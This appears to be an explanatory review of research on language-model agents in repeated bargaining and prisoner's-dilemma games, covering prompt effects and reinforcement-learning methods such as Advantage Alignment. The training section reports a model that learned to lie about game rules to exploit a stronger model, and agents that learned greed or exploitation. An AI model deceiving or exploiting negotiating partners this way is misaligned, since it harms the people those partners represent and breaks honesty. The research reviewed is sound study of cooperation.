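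An exception arises when the partner habitually claims too little, as many models do. Suppose B has claimed 36 in all nine earlier rounds. A can claim 64 in round ten because B cannot retaliate later, and this has a higher expected payoff than a safe claim of 50 if B is more than 78% likely to claim 36 again.

A change of partner should also matter more under the proportional rule than in the demand game. Under the proportional rule, an agent that never meets the same partner twice loses nothing by claiming everything. In the demand game, it still does best by claiming 50 if it expects strangers to do the same.

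None of these studies tested the prediction that the two games end differently, and Affonso doesn't report his models' demands by round. His commons dilemma gives weak evidence that Gemini might be greedy even when greed is risky. Overharvesting in that game also leaves both players with nothing, and Gemini 3 Pro's last-round cooperation rate was zero for the group of games that includes it. The evidence is weak because Affonso doesn't say which harvests count as cooperative.

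His public files should show whether demands rise between rounds nine and ten. The other half of the test needs a new experiment under the proportional rule, with the same models and a scripted partner that stays fair to the end. Each game should also have a version without an announced last round, to separate the effect of the ending from any gradual change in the agents' demands.

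## Can instructions or training produce an agent that punishes greed and then forgives?

Both instructions and training can produce such an agent, at least in small tests. With one sentence about fairness added to their instructions, four of five models punished a defection in the prisoner's dilemma and then offered cooperation again. A modified form of reinforcement learning taught small models something similar in games where they split items. But other added sentences remove the reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma just as easily, and a quarter of the training runs in the splitting games ended in greed.

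### Nine sentences

Pal and colleagues repeated their test with invented previous rounds, each time adding one of nine sentences to the prompt. They again asked for each move 50 times. The table gives the strategy closest to each model's answers. "Defects" and "cooperates" mean that the model always or nearly always makes that move, whatever happened in the previous round.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
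|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forgiver | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger | Forgiver / win-stay lose-shift | Generous tit-for-tat |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects | Grim trigger |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Defects | Mostly defects | Mostly defects | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
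| "Think about winning." | Defects | Mostly defects | Defects | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Play like a pro." | Win-stay lose-shift | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger | Forgiver / win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | Cooperates | Forgiver | Cooperates | Forgiver / cooperates | Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | Forgiver | Mostly cooperates | Forgiver / cooperates | Forgiver | Forgiver |
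| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Cooperates | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Forgiver |

The sentence about fair outcomes comes closest to producing an agent that punishes and then forgives. GPT-4o changed the most, from grim trigger to Forgiver. It still retaliated 47 out of 50 times after being exploited, but cooperated every time after both players defected.

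The same sentence made Gemini too generous. It cooperated 48 times out of 50 immediately after being exploited, so a partner that always defected would earn about 4.8 points a round and leave Gemini with almost nothing. The instruction "Be a saint" had the same effect on four of the models. Telling a model to be nice can therefore stop it from punishing exploitation as well as from holding a grudge.

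Forgiver would protect a fair split better under the proportional rule than it protects cooperation in the standard prisoner's dilemma, where constant defection earns as much against it as cooperation does. In the hats-and-books game, a partner that always claims everything would alternate between 105 and 55 points, averaging 80, compared with 100 for being fair. This assumes the models would apply the same strategy to items, which Pal and colleagues didn't test.

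### Why one sentence is a weak guarantee

The most worrying of the nine sentences is probably "Maximize your own number of points", because it adds so little to the prompt, which already stated that the model's final reward was its total number of points. Yet it turned Claude from Forgiver into a constant defector. Two copies of Claude following this instruction would each earn 1 point a round instead of 3.

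People who send an agent to bargain for them will often ask it for something like the best possible price. A shopper who does this might not mean that the agent should stop cooperating with a seller it deals with every week. If an agent reciprocates in a test with a neutral prompt, that is weak evidence of how it will behave under the shopper's prompt. The seller's agent can't see the shopper's prompt, so it can't tell whether a previously fair partner has new instructions.

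Pal and colleagues' setup may exaggerate the problem, because in every experiment they also gave the models a general instruction to follow specified goals, which could make them take the added sentence more literally. But Guo's "fair" and "selfish" role prompts shifted GPT-4's play in the same direction.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025) asked models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing single moves, and found that the prompt's format changed how well aggressive strategies did against cooperative ones. According to Pal and colleagues' summary of this work, GPT-4o wrote more effective aggressive strategies than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the prompt used the language of game theory.

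### Two games about splitting items

The best evidence on training comes from Piche and colleagues, who used the prisoner's dilemma and two splitting games. Both splitting games last ten rounds and use the proportional split rule.

In the first, **Split No-Comm**, the agents can't talk. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program offers ten hats, ten books and ten balls, and sets each agent's value for each kind of item at 1 or 10 points.
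2. Both agents see all the values, their own and the partner's.
3. Each agent states how many of each item it wants to keep.
4. The program divides the items by the proportional rule and shows both agents the claims before the next round.

The two agents' values are random, but they must differ for at least one kind of item and add up to the same total. With three kinds of items, each agent therefore always values one kind more than the other agent does, and they value the third kind equally. Every round is the hats-and-books game with a third item added. Fair agents each take what they value more and split the third item.

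In **Trust-and-Split**, the agents divide ten coins and have to talk, because neither knows at first who values the coins more:

1. Each agent receives a private hand: rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, the other at 1.
2. The agents take turns to send one message each.
3. Each agent states how many coins it wants.
4. The program applies the proportional rule, then reveals both hands and both claims before the next round.

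An agent can lie about its hand, but its partner will find out before the next round and can respond.

The table gives the average points per agent per round that follow from these rules. The Split No-Comm averages are based on the assumption that the item both agents value equally is worth 1 point as often as 10. A "greedy" agent claims everything but doesn't lie.

| | Both fair | One greedy: greedy agent / fair agent | Both greedy |
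|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 141.7 / 68.3 | 82.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 52.5 / 25 | 27.5 |

Both games are prisoner's dilemmas on average. The third item makes greed more tempting in Split No-Comm than in the two-item version, because an agent that claims all the balls gets two-thirds of them if its partner asks for half.

### Telling a model to play tit-for-tat

Instead of training an agent, one can describe the desired strategy in the prompt. Piche and colleagues wrote tit-for-tat prompts for all three of their games, and comparing the prompts shows why the strategy is harder to describe for a splitting game.

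In the prisoner's dilemma, the instruction is to choose A in the first round and then copy the partner's last choice. The model only has to find one letter in the record and repeat it.

In Split No-Comm, the model has to work out whether its partner cooperated by comparing the partner's three claims with the previous round's values, which have since changed. It must then calculate three claims of its own. If the partner claims three of the ten books it should have left alone, it has neither cooperated nor defected by the prompt's definitions, so the model has to decide whether the partner deserves punishment.

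The Trust-and-Split prompt defines defecting as lying about one's hand and claiming all ten coins, so an agent that follows it has to lie to punish a partner. This could easily backfire when the punisher has the winning hand. If it tells the truth, a fair partner leaves it all ten coins, worth 100 points. If it pretends to have the losing hand and the partner believes it, both claim ten coins. The punisher then gets 50 points, and the partner gets 5 instead of nothing.

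An agent with the winning hand can't really punish its partner in this game, because the partner has nothing to lose that round. It can punish only when it holds the losing hand. If it then claims all the coins, it gains 5 points and the partner loses 50. Which agent gets the losing hand is random, so the agent has to wait in half of all rounds. Greed is still a bad idea for a partner that expects more rounds, because taking an extra 5 points now brings a 50% chance of losing 50 in the next round, an expected loss of 25.

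The prompts also don't allow for mistakes, which tit-for-tat handles badly. GPT-4 forgave its partner after Akata and colleagues mentioned that the partner could make mistakes, so a similar statement may be worth adding to these prompts.

### Ordinary training makes agents greedy

Reinforcement learning lets a model play many games and makes the moves that led to good results more likely. Piche and colleagues first used the standard method, which rewards each agent only for its own points. They trained open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by changing a small set of added weights.

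Moves were judged by comparing games that started from the same random seed, so the agents faced the same values or hands in each. An agent's *advantage* in a round is the number of points it earned from that round onward, with later points counting for less, minus the average in the other games with that seed. Training makes the agent's moves in that round more likely in future if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

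All the models ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they were fairly cooperative at first and gradually moved toward defection. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy agents would before becoming greedy too, while Llama and Gemma became greedy right away. In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to claim as much as possible of everything, including the items they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then both claimed all ten coins.

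We would expect this from the payoffs. Unless the partner reliably punishes greed, claiming everything earns a few points more than a fair claim, so training reinforces it in both agents.

The greedy agents also learned to cheat stronger models. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a copy of GPT-5 nano that didn't learn. After about 150 training steps, Qwen began to exploit it. In one exchange, Qwen claimed that scissors beats rock, and GPT-5 nano accepted both the claim and the unfair split based on it. If an agent with the losing hand gets all ten coins this way, it gains 10 points and its partner loses 100. The researchers ran this experiment only once because of the cost, but the larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, was deceived in the same way. Its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was lying.

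When training rewarded both agents for their combined points, they earned the maximum together in Trust-and-Split but let greedy agents exploit them. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same problem in an earlier splitting game with small neural networks, where agents with shared rewards kept cooperating after a partner turned greedy. Liu and colleagues' forward-looking model may have the same weakness.

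### How Advantage Alignment works

Piche and colleagues' remedy is Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues developed for small networks. It keeps each agent's own reward but changes the number that determines whether a move becomes more likely. For agent 1 in round *t*, the ordinary number is its advantage *A*¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

*A*¹ₜ + *βγ* · *A*²ₜ · Σ *γ*^(*t*−*k*) *A*¹ₖ

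where the sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*. *A*²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the current round. The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1 and makes recent rounds count for more than older ones, and *β* sets the strength of the added term.

The added term multiplies how well the partner is doing now by how well the agent has done so far. This makes the agent more likely to help the partner if earlier rounds went well for the agent, and more likely to hurt the partner if they went badly.

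For example, Piche and colleagues set *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9 for Split No-Comm and divide all points by 100 during training. Suppose a fair claim in round 3 has an advantage of −0.05 for the agent and +0.50 for its partner, and a greedy claim reverses both signs. If the agent had an advantage of +0.20 in both earlier rounds, the sum is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.81 × 0.20 = 0.342. If it had −0.20 in both, the sum is −0.342. The added term for a fair claim after good rounds is then 0.9 × 0.50 × 0.342 = 0.154.

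| Claim in round 3 | Ordinary training | After two good rounds | After two bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | −0.05 | −0.05 + 0.154 = **+0.104** | −0.05 − 0.154 = **−0.204** |
| Greedy | +0.05 | +0.05 − 0.154 = **−0.104** | +0.05 + 0.154 = **+0.204** |

Ordinary training favors the greedy claim after both good and bad rounds. With the added term, training favors the fair claim after good rounds and the greedy one after bad rounds. The agent can learn to tell the two apart because it reads the record of earlier rounds, and the result is something like tit-for-tat.

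Duque and colleagues derive the term by assuming that the partner learns to increase its own points and is more likely to choose an action the more points it expects to earn from it. An agent can then influence the partner by changing what the partner's actions lead to. If the partner's earlier moves were good for the agent, the agent should reward them so that the partner repeats them.

The agent calculates none of this during a game and doesn't need to see its partner's rewards then.

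The formula does not guarantee quick forgiveness. Suppose an agent has one bad round with an advantage of −0.5, followed by good rounds with advantages of +0.1 each. With *γ* = 0.9, the sum stays negative until four good rounds have passed. These numbers are invented, and real advantages would vary, but they show that training can favor several rounds of punishment for a single greedy claim.

The strength of the term, *β*, also matters. With *β* at zero, the method is ordinary training, and three runs with that setting failed to learn cooperation. If *β* is too large, agents can do badly themselves so that harming the partner counts as a success, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value in each game that reliably moved the agents away from greed.

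### What the trained agents did

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents played tit-for-tat. They cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperated, and they lost only the first round to a program that always defected. Over ten rounds against the program that always defects, tit-for-tat earns 9 points, 1 less than defecting from the start.

An early version of the paper reports that the trained agents earned about 86% of what full cooperation would bring in Split No-Comm. Two greedy agents already earn 65% under the payoffs above, so the trained agents achieved about 60% of the possible improvement. Against a program that always claimed everything, they earned only slightly less than they would have by playing greedily.

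In Trust-and-Split, most of the trained agents learned to claim close to ten coins with the winning hand and close to none with the losing hand. They cooperated with agents trained on combined points but almost always claimed everything against greedy ones.

These averages combine successful and failed runs. Piche and colleagues trained eight agents per game from different random seeds. In each of the splitting games, two of the eight ended with the payoff expected from permanent greed. If the other six had cooperated perfectly in Split No-Comm, the average would be 91% of full cooperation, so failed runs could explain much of the shortfall. The failures seem partly technical. The probabilities used in training gradually stopped matching those used to generate the moves, and the agents' language deteriorated until they often broke the required answer format.

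The most convincing test reversed the experiment with GPT-5 nano. Piche and colleagues froze a trained agent and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an opponent against it in Trust-and-Split. The opponent was free to learn greed or deception, but it learned to cooperate and split fairly because that earned it more against an agent that punished greed. The same kind of training had produced greed between two learners and deception against GPT-5 nano.

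Whether the agents forgive is less certain. The paper prints one example for each game in which cooperation returns:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner defects, the trained agent defects in round 3, and it cooperates in rounds 4 and 5 once the partner does.
- In Split No-Comm, the partner is greedy in round 2. The agent claims everything in rounds 3 and 4, then goes back to fair claims after the partner has done so.
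- In Trust-and-Split, the partner claims all ten coins with the losing hand, and the agent does the same in round 7. The partner then claims nothing with the losing hand in round 8, and in round 9 the agent returns the favor.

But the early version also describes the usual strategy in Split No-Comm as closer to grim trigger, since one greedy claim could lead to lasting greed. The later example shows that a trained agent can forgive in this game, but not how often it does. High payoffs between trained agents don't show how often they forgive either, because agents that are never greedy with each other never need to forgive.

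Training produced reciprocity under a prompt that might otherwise have discouraged it. Piche and colleagues told their agents to maximize their total points over the whole game. A similar instruction made Claude defect constantly in Pal and colleagues' test. But Piche and colleagues' agents trained and played under the same prompt, so this doesn't show that they would stay reciprocal if a user asked them to beat the other agent.

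### Other partners, and other ways to train

The trained agents are small by 2026 standards, and each game had two players. A training run took between 6 and 48 hours on a single data-center processor, so the method needs little compute at this scale. It might work better on larger models, which follow the answer format more reliably, but these models could also find subtler ways to be greedy.

Versions of the method for small networks have worked with more players. Duque and colleagues used it for seven agents that harvest apples from a shared orchard, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) reports good results with up to ten agents in a simulated market. The second paper also finds that the method works partly because of an error in estimating future rewards. Early in training, the network that makes these estimates lags behind the agents' improving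 play. Rewards then exceed the estimates, so past advantages are positive and the added term pushes agents to help each other.

Piche and colleagues compare each game with the others in its group, so the advantages for any round add up to zero across the group and their language models can't benefit from this error. The models' initial tendency to cooperate may give them a different head start, but that tendency was strongest in the prisoner's dilemma and weak or absent in the splitting games.

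Training also requires knowing the partner's rewards. This isn't a serious obstacle when a developer trains an agent against copies of itself, as Piche and colleagues did, with about half of the games against earlier versions. But the agent couldn't keep learning this way in real negotiations, since another company is unlikely to reveal what each deal is worth to it.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, avoid this requirement. They trained small sequence models, which predict the next step from the record so far, on the prisoner's dilemma using only each model's own rewards. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a program with randomly chosen responses. The agents had to work out from how the game went what kind of partner they faced, and they learned to cooperate with each other. When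 the researchers removed the programs, or told the agents who their partner was, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation between their agents to mutual pressure. An agent that has met many kinds of partners learns to adapt within a game, which makes it easy to exploit. A new agent trained against a frozen copy learned to pressure it into unfair cooperation and took the larger share. When two agents trained this way played each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation. In a demand game, the same adaptability could lead an agent to claim 30 as soon as it recognized that its partner would always claim 70. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) also looks for a way to sustain cooperation and resist exploitation using only each agent's own reward. Neither approach has yet produced a language model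 that splits a resource fairly.

Learning to influence a partner doesn't necessarily lead to fairness. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents learned to steer how their opponents developed over many games. They steered opponents into outcomes that favored themselves in some games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and toward cooperation in others, including a modified prisoner's dilemma.

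It is also uncertain how agents would respond to partners outside the training set. Piche and colleagues tested their agents mainly against partners that were consistently fair, consistently greedy or still learning. A real partner might be greedy every third round, claim slightly too much, or miscalculate. A tit-for-tat agent handles the first case well, but neither the tit-for-tat prompts nor the fixed test partners cover whether it should punish a claim of six coins instead of five.

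Agents could also learn to be greedy in the last round. The prompt doesn't give the number of rounds, but every practice game had ten, so an agent could learn when the game ends. The added term might not prevent this greed, because it shrinks along with past advantages, which approach zero once nearly all games go equally well. An agent that claims everything in round ten would then gain a few points without being punished. This would barely change payoffs averaged over the whole game, but it would be visible in the claims from round ten.
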